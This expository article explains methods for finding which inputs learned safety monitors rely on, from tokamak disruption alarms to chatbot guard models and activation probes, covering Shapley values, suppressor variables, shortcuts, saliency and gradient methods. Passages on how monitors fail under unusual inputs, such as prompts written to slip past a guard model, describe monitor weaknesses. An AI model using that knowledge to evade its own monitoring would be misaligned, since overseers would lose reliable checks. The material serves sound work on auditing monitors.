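# Identifying which input features a learned safety monitor relies on

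## What does it mean for a safety monitor to rely on an input feature?

A learned safety monitor is a classifier trained on examples of dangerous and harmless cases. It scores new cases, and its scores trigger alarms, blocks or reviews. Such monitors guard experimental fusion reactors, screen chatbot prompts and check the internal states of AI models for signs of misuse. Developers usually report a monitor's accuracy, meaning how many dangerous cases it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Accuracy does not show which input properties the score depends on. A monitor that depends on the wrong properties can do well in every test its developers run and still fail once conditions change.

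Researchers have several kinds of methods for finding those properties. Sensitivity analysis measures how the output responds to changes in each input, attribution methods divide a score among the inputs, and removal tests take inputs away and record how the output changes. The methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things, so the terms need precise definitions. An *input channel* is one separately identifiable input to the monitor. A *feature* is any property of the input that the monitor can respond to. It can be a single channel, such as a density reading, or a pattern across several, such as density rising while a current falls.

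### Three kinds of monitor

The oldest kind of safety monitor reads physical sensors. A tokamak is a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Sometimes the plasma escapes within milliseconds, which physicists call a disruption, and the heat and electromagnetic forces can damage the vessel. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for one such machine in China. The alarm reads eight channels: two measurements of radiation, the plasma current and its reference value, the current in the toroidal field coils, the density at the core, and the plasma's vertical and horizontal displacement. Each channel supplies 20 milliseconds of readings at one per millisecond, so the alarm uses 160 numbers each time it predicts the probability of a disruption. When that probability passes a threshold,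 the control system injects gas to cool the plasma in a controlled way.

Sensor channels usually have names and units, but their meaning can still be unclear. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses twelve channels per machine for its neural networks on two other tokamaks, and it identifies three of the twelve only by their database column names, with no physical interpretation.

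A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Its channels are tokens, the words and pieces of words that it splits text into. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents one version that writes out a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and another that classifies token by token while a chatbot is still answering. A written verdict is also computed from numerical scores. In *SEALGuard* (2025), a guard model for Southeast Asian languages, the final layer gives each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary a number, the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities, and the most probable first token, "safe" or "unsafe", is the decision. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability of "unsafe" directly at each token instead of writing a verdict. Its input includes a short safety policy and a list of 27 categories alongside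 the prompt and the response, so some of its channels hold text that no user wrote.

Activation probes read no text at all. While a language model processes a prompt, it computes at each layer a long list of numbers for every token, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Probes are cheap because the language model has to compute the activations anyway, which is one reason Google DeepMind has put them to use in its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form, the linear probe. If x_j is the list of d activations at token j, and w is a list of d learned weights, the probe computes the weighted sum w·x_j at each of the n tokens and averages:

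f = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

The system adds a constant to the probe's weighted sum of activations, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and acts if that value exceeds a threshold. Each input channel here is one of the d activation dimensions and has no name or unit, so a list of the channels a probe weights heavily does not yet identify a feature that a person could recognise.

### From inputs to a score

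A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and the last layer produces the score. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. The *gradient* of the score with respect to the inputs lists, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. For the score 2a − b, the gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b, whatever the values of a and b. In a network with nonlinear units, the gradient depends on the input values, and a single backward calculation through the layers gives all its entries. Words can't be increased slightly, so for text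 the gradient is taken with respect to the list of numbers by which the network represents each token.

### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

A monitor relies on a feature if its output changes when the feature changes and everything else stays fixed. This is a causal definition, and the causes are the numbers given to the algorithm. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes these numbers from the true properties of the object they describe. In a tokamak, a real change in density would also alter the radiation, and working out all the consequences takes plasma physics, which isn't needed to change only the number on the density channel. The inputs cause the output because the program computes the output from them, so anyone who has the program can change an input and observe the effect as often as they like.

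Identifying which input features a safety monitor relies on requires running the monitor. Even though a prediction cannot alter its own inputs and no hidden factor influences both an input and the output, *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) concludes that observation alone cannot in general identify the direct causes of a model's output.

An intervention also needs a replacement value, usually called the *baseline*. Janzing and colleagues point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines: all zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data, or something suited to the material, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. A guard model may rely on the word "bomb"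 when the baseline is "cake" but hardly at all when it is "grenade".

A monitor's reliance on a feature is different from the feature's correlation with the label, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a monitor might have two sensors that always agree, each reading 0 or 1, and a score that copies the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the second sensor predicts danger exactly as well as the first, but the monitor does not rely on it because changing x₂ cannot change the score.

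The same two sensors show that a monitor can rely on a feature that a retrained monitor could do without. If engineers delete the first sensor and retrain, the new monitor will copy the second and be just as accurate. But the deployed monitor still fails if the first sensor's cable breaks. The training method also affects which features a monitor relies on. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the lasso, a common way of fitting a linear model, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group, whereas the elastic net spreads the weight across the group. Two monitors fitted to the same data can therefore rely on different inputs.

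*Sensitivity* is narrower than reliance. It describes how the monitor's output responds to a small change at one particular input, and is usually measured by the gradient. Suppose the density is so far above a safe limit that an alarm score has levelled off at its maximum. Lowering the density slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, yet halving the density would switch the alarm off.

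Finally, an *attribution* divides one score among the inputs, and it can give a share of zero to an input the monitor relies on heavily. For a linear model, one standard attribution gives input i the share β_i(x_i − μ_i), where β_i is the input's weight, x_i its present value and μ_i its average. An input at its average therefore gets no share, however large its weight. The zero correctly shows that the input contributed nothing to this score's difference from the average, but it is a poor guide to how the score would change if the input changed.

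### True to the model or true to the data

Scoring the importance of each input requires specifying what the monitor would output given only some of the inputs. Researchers have disagreed for years about how to fill in the missing inputs, mostly when computing the Shapley value. This rule from game theory adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages those changes over all possible orders.

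The *observational* approach fills in the missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. The *interventional* approach draws them from their usual distribution, as if the known ones carried no information about them. Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the two agreeing sensors. Suppose both read 1, and 0 and 1 are equally common overall, so the expected score is 1/2 before either reading is known. Under the observational approach, learning that the second sensor reads 1 raises the expected score to 1, because the first sensor must also read 1. The second sensor therefore gets a credit of 1/2 if its reading is revealed before the first sensor's and 0 if it is revealed after, for an average of 1/4. Under the interventional approach, it gets no credit in either order. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional approach is right, because the observational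 approach gives credit to an input that the function does not depend on.

Critics of the interventional approach reply that it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that could never occur. In the two-sensor case, it computes the score when the sensors disagree, even though they never disagree in the data. This objection has less force for a safety monitor than it might elsewhere, because faulty sensors and people trying to get a prompt past a filter both produce unnatural combinations.

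Chen and colleagues argue that each side is right about a different question, with interventional values being "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people, and then measured the importance of body mass index, which the model never received. Interventional values assigned it no importance, while observational values assigned it some because it correlates with the other measurements. In a second case, a model predicted which borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants could reset their top-ranked features to the average. Following the interventional rankings lowered their predicted risk far more, because the observational rankings led some applicants to change features that had little effect on the score. In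 a third case, they simulated a drug response from 40 genes out of 1,000, fitted a sparse model and tried to recover the 40 from its importance scores. The observational ranking found more of them, because it gave credit to informative genes that the model had left out.

If the inputs are independent, the two approaches agree and the choice between them doesn't matter. Sarpong and Commey restate this condition in their 2026 survey, and they consider the question of which method is correct usually ill-posed unless its assumptions are stated. A monitor's inputs are unlikely to be independent. For example, two of the eight EXL-50U channels are the plasma current and its reference value, which should track each other whenever the control system works.

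The interventional reading fits the question of what a deployed monitor relies on, because that question is about the model. The observational reading is still useful, because a monitor may depend indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers withheld, through inputs correlated with it. Chen and colleagues note that observational values can reveal this dependence.

### Suppressor variables

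The hardest cases for both sides are *suppressor variables*, which carry no signal about the target on their own but help a model cancel noise in another input. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example with a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified formula, measured glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. A healthy patient who ate 110 units averages 129, and a diabetic who ate nothing averages 125. A model cannot tell these two patients apart from glucose alone, so a good model subtracts the effect of breakfast. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes here, yet observational Shapley values give it a negative score, as though a large breakfast protected against the disease.

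Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think such cases undermine the idea of a model "using" a feature. They want methods to assign non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adopts this criterion as a tentative definition of importance. Most popular methods, including interventional ones, violate it. Removal tests do not help, because deleting a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so the suppressor looks important.

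In the smallest example from Haufe and colleagues, x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of the target y. The best model adds the two inputs and recovers y exactly. If x₂ rises by one in the world, x₁ falls by one and the output stays the same, so they describe the model as invariant to x₂. But if only the recorded value of x₂ rises by one, with x₁ held fixed, the output rises by one. The model therefore relies on x₂ under the definition above, and a broken sensor on that channel would corrupt every prediction. Both claims are correct, and they differ because they describe different interventions.

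Haufe and colleagues establish that a model's reliance on an input does not reveal why the model depends on it. A developer who finds that an alarm relies on the coil current cannot infer that the current indicates danger, because it may only correct another reading. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that gives breakfast no importance, but it requires a diagram of what causes what in the world, which few developers of guard models or probes could draw. Scoring each input by its own association with the target avoids suppressors without such a diagram, but it misses any information that exists only in combination, as when danger means that exactly one of two valves is open.

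### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the developers want the monitor to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. The two differ in shape, in number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and, in this data set, in their position in the picture. People sort them by shape, but a standard neural network learned to use position.

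Test accuracy could not have exposed this as long as the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. A rule based on shape and a rule based on position give the same answer on every such picture, so they get the same test score. Telling them apart requires pictures in which shape and position conflict, either edited for that purpose or collected under different conditions. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) similarly notes that a shortcut solution has low error on data like the training data but far higher error than a good solution on data from elsewhere.

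The Qwen Team tried to keep its guard model from learning shortcuts by writing training prompts in matched pairs. For example, it paired "How to make a bomb" with the harmless "How to make a cake" so that the model would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of danger. This method addresses only the cues its designers thought of, so measurement is needed to find out whether the trained model relies on others.

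Results from EXL-50U show how much the source of the test data can matter. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled their discharges before dividing them into training and test sets, the alarm caught 84.1% of disruptions and raised false alarms on 7.2% of harmless discharges. On 160 later discharges, it caught 82.4% of disruptions, but the false alarm rate rose to 16.5% (18 of 109 harmless discharges). They note that shuffling generally makes a model look better, because it mixes operating periods and makes the two sets more alike. False alarms may have risen because the alarm relies on something specific to the earlier periods, or because the machine's operation changed more generally, with no shortcut involved. The error counts do not show which input channel, if any, was responsible.

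An experiment can settle the factual question of whether a monitor relies on a feature, but calling that feature a shortcut requires a judgement about what the monitor is for.

### A toy monitor

Real monitors rarely come with a known answer to the question of what they rely on. A very small artificial one does:

F = min(1, k + t) × r

Each of the three features is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first, k, is an alarming keyword in the text, t is a tag that marks the topic as dangerous, and r is a request for help to act. The sum k + t counts the signs of danger, and the minimum caps it at 1, so a text with both signs scores no higher than a text with one. Multiplying by r sets the score to 0 if there is no such request. The monitor therefore raises an alarm if the text contains a request for help to act and has the keyword, the tag or both.

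A question about the history of explosives might have k = 1, t = 1 and r = 0, for a score of 0. A request for assembly instructions that avoids the keyword but carries the tag has k = 0, t = 1 and r = 1, and scores 1. Three of the eight possible combinations score 1. The monitor relies on all three features. When k = 1, t = 0 and r = 1, setting either k or r to 0 changes the score from 1 to 0. When k = 0, t = 1 and r = 1, setting t to 0 does the same.

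## How were important inputs found in small neural networks, and how well did it work?

In the 1990s a typical neural network had one hidden layer of units between its inputs and its output, and researchers could retrain it many times. Data were scarce, and a network with many irrelevant inputs could fit chance patterns in a small training set and then do worse on new cases. Researchers therefore looked for ways to tell which inputs were worth keeping. Engineers used such methods on a 2004 disruption alarm for JET, a large tokamak in England.

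Most of the methods give each input an importance score, called its *saliency*, and delete the inputs that score lowest. Zero-order methods use only the trained network's weights. First-order methods use the gradient or directly measure the kind of change it approximates. Second-order methods also use second derivatives, which describe how quickly the gradient changes.

### Reading the weights

Write w_ij for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j for the weight from that hidden unit to the output. An input reaches the output along one path through each hidden unit, and the product w_ij·v_j measures the strength of that path. In 1991 G. D. Garson proposed taking the size of each product, dividing it by the total for all inputs passing through the same hidden unit, and adding up the shares:

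S_i = Σ_j ( |w_ij·v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj·v_j| )

If a network has two hidden units, and an input supplies 60% of the weight entering one and 20% of the weight entering the other, the input's relative importance is the average of these shares, 40%.

The output weight v_j appears in both the top and the bottom of each fraction, so it cancels. With a single output, a hidden unit that barely affects the score therefore counts as much as one that dominates it. A 1997 measure by Yacoub and Bennani avoids this by multiplying each share by the hidden unit's own share of the output weights:

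S_i = Σ_j ( |w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj| ) × ( |v_j| / Σ_m |v_m| )

Both formulas ignore signs. Kingston, Maier and Lambert (2003), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, point out that an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects ought to cancel, but Garson's formula adds them. The usual alternative keeps the signs and sums the products, C_i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j. According to the documentation for NeuralNetTools' *olden* function, this method also extends to networks with several hidden layers, whereas Garson designed his for one.

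Tests of the signed sum and Garson's method on simulated data, where the true importance of each input is known, have given opposite results. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) found in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* that the signed sum's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's scored lowest. Fischer (2015) argued that most such comparisons had methodological flaws, ran a new simulation, and found Garson's method preferable to the signed sum on every sample.

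A small example shows why neither formula can be right in general. Suppose x is a plasma's vertical displacement from the centre of the vessel, and each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero. In one network, the hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output adds them. The score is then |x|, which rises when the plasma drifts up or down. In a second network, both hidden units compute max(0, x) and the output subtracts one from the other, so the score is always zero. The path products are +1 and −1 in both networks, so any measure built from them gives x the same importance in both, even though only the first network's score depends on x.

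An input's weights also depend on its units. If engineers record a current in amperes instead of kiloamperes, the numbers are a thousand times larger, so the weights on that input must be a thousandth of the size to compute the same thing. Comparing weights therefore makes sense only after rescaling the inputs to a common range.

Kingston and colleagues tested a network on a time series generated by a known rule. Each value was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. The network's inputs were the last 15 values. One trained version, with two hidden units, had signed sums of about 3.5 for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are not in the rule. The largest sum for the three inputs in the rule was about 1.3 in size. Yet this network's error was 0.542, slightly lower than the 0.544 of a network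 given only those three inputs.

They concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that its error did not reveal this. But the two networks' outputs nearly coincided when plotted, so the two irrelevant inputs may instead have had large weights but little effect on the output. Changing those inputs and recording the output would have shown which explanation was right.

The same experiment produced the right answer once Kingston and colleagues added a significance test. They shuffled the target values, which destroys any real relationship, and retrained the network. They repeated this many times to see how large the signed sums become by chance, then kept an input only if its sum in the real network exceeded 95% of the chance values. After several rounds of deletion and retraining, only the three correct inputs remained, with weights close to the true ones (the better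 of two training algorithms gave 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56).

### Derivatives and replacement by the average

Ruck, Rogers and Kabrisky proposed in 1990 to score an input by how steeply the output responds to it. With f for the network's output and N training cases, the score is the average size of the derivative:

S_i = (1/N) Σ_n |∂f/∂x_i| at case n

For a network with one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum as its output, the derivative on any one case is

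∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j w_ij · g′(a_j) · v_j

Here a_j is the total input to hidden unit j, and g′(a_j) is the slope of the unit's nonlinear function at that total. The derivative is a sum of the same path products as before, each multiplied by its hidden unit's slope on that case. *Feature saliency measures* (1997) surveys both kinds of score and derives several relationships between them.

The slopes alone distinguish the two displacement networks. In the first, only one hidden unit is active at a time, so the derivative is +1 above the centre and −1 below it, and its average absolute value is 1. In the second, both units are active together and their contributions cancel on every case, so the average is 0. Taking absolute values before averaging matters because the first network's plain average would be near zero if the plasma drifted up as often as down.

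An average over all cases can also hide an input that matters only in a few. This is a problem for an alarm, which has to detect dangerous cases in mostly harmless data. Romero and Sopena (2008), reviewing the literature in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, report that some researchers used the largest derivative instead of the average. They also describe a way to choose the cutoff for removing inputs, which is to train the network with an added input of pure noise and then delete any real input whose saliency is no higher than the noise input's could plausibly be.

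The derivative covers only small changes. Moody and Utans (1992), in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, made a large one, replacing an input by its average on every training case and recording how much the error grew:

S_i = E(with x_i replaced by its average) − E(with x_i as recorded)

E is the average squared difference between output and label. The baseline is the input's average value, which suits a continuous reading better than an on/off input, whose average may be a value like 0.5 that never occurs. Because the score is a change in error, it measures how much an input helps the network's accuracy. If replacing an input moved half the outputs closer to their labels and the other half farther away by the same amount, the input would score about zero even though the network relied on it.

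Moody and Utans applied the method to predicting the credit ratings of 196 firms from 10 financial ratios, using a network with three hidden units. They estimated the error on new firms by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a network on each part after training it on the other four. The estimated error was lowest after they deleted the two inputs with the smallest scores. Separately, they used the second-order method described below to delete nine individual weights, five of which belonged to the two deleted inputs, so the deletions largely overlapped. Combining both sets of deletions cut the network from 37 weights to 27 and lowered the cross-validation error from 1.807 to 1.697. The smaller network placed 134 firms within one step of the correct rating, compared with 131 before. Part of this modest gain may be luck, because they reported the same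 error estimate that they had used to choose what to delete.

### Second derivatives

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to know how much a network's error would rise if they deleted a single weight. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have taken too long, so they worked out a prediction. If each weight u_i changes by δu_i, the error E changes by

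δE = Σ_i g_i·δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii·δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij·δu_i·δu_j + smaller terms

The g_i are the slopes of the error with respect to each weight. The h_ii are its second derivatives, or curvatures, and the h_ij describe how changing one weight alters the slope for another. Three assumptions simplify this. If training has reached a minimum, every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes. If the weights do not interact, the third sum vanishes too. If the error surface is close to quadratic, the smaller terms can go. Deleting weight k means changing it by −u_k, which leaves

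s_k = ½ · h_kk · u_k²

A large weight can therefore matter less than a small one. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.125.

The test network read handwritten digits from postal codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that the prediction was too low, partly because the neglected interactions between weights mattered more as more weights were deleted. With retraining, the network performed almost as well after losing about 1,500 weights, or 60%.

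Removing a whole layer from an earlier, larger digit network raised the squared error tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. A saliency based on squared error may likewise be a poor predictor of whether a monitor's alarms will change, since an alarm depends only on which side of a threshold the score falls.

Optimal Cell Damage, which Cibas and colleagues published in 1994, turns the weight saliencies into a score for an input by adding up those of all the weights leaving it:

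S_i = Σ_j ½ · h_jj · w_ij²

where h_jj is the curvature for the weight from input i to hidden unit j. Deleting an input deletes all these weights together, which puts a strain on the assumption that they do not interact. The second displacement network is a case where it fails. Deleting either of its two paths would change the output whenever x is positive, so each weight has a substantial saliency, and so does their sum. Deleting both paths changes nothing.

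Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second Order Derivatives for Network Pruning*, kept the interaction terms in a method they called Optimal Brain Surgeon. They trained networks on XOR, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, and compared their method with Optimal Brain Damage and with deleting the smallest weights. Only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the correct weights every time. Hassibi and Stork explain that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, because small weights can be necessary for a low error.

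*Automatic relevance determination* builds the judgement into training. David MacKay, who used it in an energy-forecasting competition in the early 1990s, gave each input its own penalty on the size of its weights, so that training minimises

E + Σ_i (α_i/2) Σ_j w_ij²

A large penalty α_i pushes all the weights from input i towards zero. The method estimates the penalties from the data, alternating between fitting the weights and updating the penalties. If an input does little to explain the labels, its penalty grows and its weights shrink until it has almost no effect. Updating the penalties requires an estimate of how tightly the data constrain each weight, which comes from the second derivatives. A related method in Romero and Sopena's review adds random noise to each input during training, adjusting the amount separately for each input. It treats inputs that can take a lot of noise as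 unimportant.

### Backward elimination

An input's saliency measures its role in a network that still has all the other inputs. Suppose the keyword k and the topic tag t always appear together in the data for the toy monitor F = min(1, k + t) × r. Setting either one to 0 never changes the score, because the other is still there, so both have a saliency of zero. But if a developer deleted both, the monitor would never raise an alarm.

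*Backward elimination* avoids this by deleting one input at a time:

1. Train the network on all the inputs.
2. Calculate a saliency for each input and rank them.
3. Delete the input with the lowest saliency.
4. Retrain the network on the inputs that remain, and rank them again.
5. Continue until the error on a validation set, meaning cases held back from training, starts to rise.

In the toy monitor, deleting k makes t indispensable, and the second ranking puts t near the top. Checking every subset of inputs would be more thorough, but 40 inputs have about a trillion subsets, while backward elimination needs at most 40 rounds.

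Researchers compared several selection methods at the end of the 1990s, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 units. One task was to classify waveforms. Each case was a random blend of two out of three triangular waves, with noise added, and the network had to identify which two. Of the 40 inputs, 21 were points on the wave and 19 were pure noise. There were only 300 training cases and 4,300 test cases.

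Every method discarded all the pure-noise inputs. A network with all 40 inputs classified 82.51% of the test cases correctly, and most of the methods raised this to about 85%. The best possible classifier for these data reaches 86%, so selection closed roughly 70% of the gap. With 4,300 test cases, chance variation in each figure is around half a percentage point, which is too little to explain the improvement. But this was an easy test, because the noise inputs had no connection with the labels or with any other input.

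In a harder task, the network had to separate two groups of points drawn from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with correlated inputs. A method that retrained the network after each deletion kept 7 inputs, while two other methods kept 10 and 11. All three had similar accuracy, so accuracy does not show which of these sets is the one that matters.

### Retraining before ranking

Romero and Sopena reviewed more than 60 papers on choosing inputs for small networks and found that few reported a significant improvement over keeping them all. They suspected the inputs had been ranked poorly. Most researchers trained one network on all the inputs and calculated every saliency from it, which assumes the network is good. If it has fitted chance patterns in irrelevant inputs, its saliencies will reflect those patterns.

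Their alternative retrains the network without each candidate input before judging that input. With 10 inputs left, they train 10 new networks, each missing one input, then permanently delete the input whose absence gives the lowest validation error. They compared this with ordinary backward elimination, which retrains only after a permanent deletion, and averaged every saliency over 100 training runs.

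Retraining the network before ranking its inputs made no difference on one artificial task, in which the class depended on whether two inputs had the same sign and 11 other inputs were redundant or irrelevant. On a second artificial task, the network had to tell which of two intertwined spirals a point lay on, given its two coordinates and 13 unnecessary inputs. Here, retraining improved accuracy and led to a smaller set of inputs. It also gave the best results on standard benchmark data. Romero and Sopena could not fully explain why the two artificial tasks differed, but they suggest that the number of training examples relative to inputs is one factor.

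Input deletion went wrong on the spirals without the extra retraining because the first network had fitted the training data perfectly by using all 15 inputs, including the noise. Removing any one of them therefore caused large errors. The saliencies barely separated useful inputs from useless ones, and the order of deletion was close to random.

Those saliencies were a poor guide to which inputs were worth keeping, but they described the network fairly because it did rely on the noise. Someone checking a deployed monitor would want to know about that reliance. Retraining before ranking is better when designing a monitor. It is the wrong method for finding out what an existing monitor relies on, because a retrained network can use different inputs, as with the two agreeing sensors.

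### What large networks change

These methods were reliable when the inputs were roughly independent, the data represented the cases the network would be used on, training had converged, and the saliencies were averaged over several training runs. Large monitors violate most of these conditions, though some violations are more serious than others.

The assumption that most clearly fails is that inputs are independent. The words in a sentence are correlated, and so are neighbouring readings in the EXL-50U alarm, which reads 20 consecutive milliseconds of every channel. Because neighbouring readings are often nearly the same, replacing one may have little effect even if the alarm depends heavily on the channel.

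Representative data are hard to get for any safety monitor. An input's saliency is an average over the cases used to compute it, and people trying to get past a guard model write prompts unlike those its developers collected. An input with a low average saliency on ordinary prompts could still decide the outcome on an unusual one.

Developers of large language models usually stop training before the error reaches a minimum. The slopes g_i are then not zero, so Optimal Brain Damage's formula leaves out part of the effect of deleting a weight. This part is fairly easy to restore because computing a slope takes little computation. The interactions between weights are much harder to include. Le Cun and colleagues considered a table of 6.5 million second derivatives enormous for a network of about 2,600 weights, and a model with seven billion weights would need one with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.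 Later pruning methods for deep networks have had to rely on approximations.

Repeated training is the most computationally demanding requirement. The number of trainings in Romero and Sopena's procedure grows with the square of the number of inputs. A full elimination would take about 36 trainings for the eight channels of the EXL-50U alarm and about 13,000 for its 160 separate readings. A probe that reads 4,096 activation dimensions would need more than eight million, even without averaging over runs. The average over 100 networks describes the training procedure, but only one of those networks is put into service, and it may rely on different inputs from the rest.

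A guard model poses a further problem for methods based on weights. In the small networks, each input had its own weights, so a researcher could add them up, calculate their curvature or penalise them as a group. A language model applies the same weights to the token at every position, and the strength of the connection between two tokens depends on the text. No fixed set of weights belongs to the fifth word of a prompt, so Garson's formula, Optimal Cell Damage and automatic relevance determination cannot show which words triggered an alarm. Derivatives and replacement tests still can, because they need only the network and the prompt.

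## How do gradient and Shapley methods score the inputs of a deep network?

Most methods for scoring the inputs of a deep network leave the network unchanged and explain one output at a time, such as the score of a prompt that set off an alarm. They use forward passes, which run the network on an input to produce its score, and backward passes, which each compute the whole gradient in a single calculation. The number of passes roughly measures how much compute a method needs.

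Methods that explore the whole range of possible inputs become impractical much sooner. Sobol sensitivity analysis varies every input across its range and calculates what share of the output's variance each one accounts for, alone or together with others. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied it to a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. With 65,536 sample points, the analysis ranked glucose, body mass index and age highest. A network retrained on those three and insulin reached about 80% test accuracy, compared with 82.5% for all eight inputs and about 69% for the other four. Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible to apply to large image networks, so for those they changed one pixel slightly and measured the response.

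### The gradient and gradient times input

The simplest score for an input is the size of the gradient at the case in question:

S_i = |∂F/∂x_i|

Computing this gradient for one case takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of inputs. Averaging it over many cases gives the derivative score used for small networks.

In the toy monitor F = min(1, k + t) × r, suppose the keyword, the topic tag and the request for help are all present, so k = t = r = 1 and the score is 1. To calculate a gradient, we let the three features also take values between 0 and 1. Since k + t = 2 is above the cap of 1, lowering k or t slightly doesn't change the score, and both derivatives are 0. The derivative for r is min(1, k + t) = 1, so the gradient for (k, t, r) is (0, 0, 1).

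*Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the input's value, x_i · ∂F/∂x_i. For a linear score, this gives each input's exact contribution. For example, the score 2a − b at a = 3 and b = 1 is 5, of which a contributes 6 and b contributes −1. For the toy monitor, the result is again (0, 0, 1), because every input equals 1. An input whose value is 0 always gets a score of 0, even if it is a sensor whose zero reading set off the alarm.

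### Saturation and shattered gradients

The zeros for k and t are an example of *saturation*, where the output has levelled off, as with the density reading far above its safe limit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, count this as a defect of gradients. They require an input to get a non-zero score if it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output differs too.

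Many monitors also end with a sigmoid function, which turns the final number into a probability p and is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.999. This shrinks all the gradients within one case by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of that case's inputs, but it makes confident alarms look far less sensitive than doubtful ones. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring the number that goes into the sigmoid instead of the probability.

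Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found a different problem in networks built from rectifiers, units that replace negative numbers with zero. They fed untrained networks 256 evenly spaced numbers between −2 and 2, one at a time, and recorded the gradient at each. With one hidden layer, neighbouring values had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, so its value at one point gave almost no information about its value nearby.

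As in the small networks, the gradient is a sum of path products, but here the sum includes only paths on which every unit is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that any given input activates half the units in a layer, and that any two inputs activate a quarter of the units in common. A path that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance, at each layer, of staying active for the other. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

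Modern networks largely avoid this with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These alone slow the decay to (3/4)^L. If the network also normalises the values inside each layer and scales down what each layer adds, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth. For a 100-layer network with each layer's contribution scaled to a tenth, Balduzzi and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.7. These results describe untrained networks, and the researchers expected training to reduce the shattering, so the formulas do not show how noisy a trained monitor's gradients are.

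Guard models are *transformers*, which have skip connections throughout. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) still found pronounced gradient noise in transformers that classify images, but found none in language models. Noise may therefore be a smaller problem for a text monitor than for one that processes camera images.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, reduces noise by averaging the gradient over N copies of the input, each with a different random disturbance e_n:

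S_i = (1/N) Σ_n ∂F/∂x_i at x + e_n

Averaging gradients over N noisy copies of the input takes N forward and N backward passes, and the result depends on the size of the noise. In the toy monitor, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 almost never brings k + t below the cap, so the scores stay at (0, 0, 1). With a standard deviation of 0.5, k + t drops below the cap in about 8% of the copies, and the scores become roughly (0.08, 0.08, 0.97).

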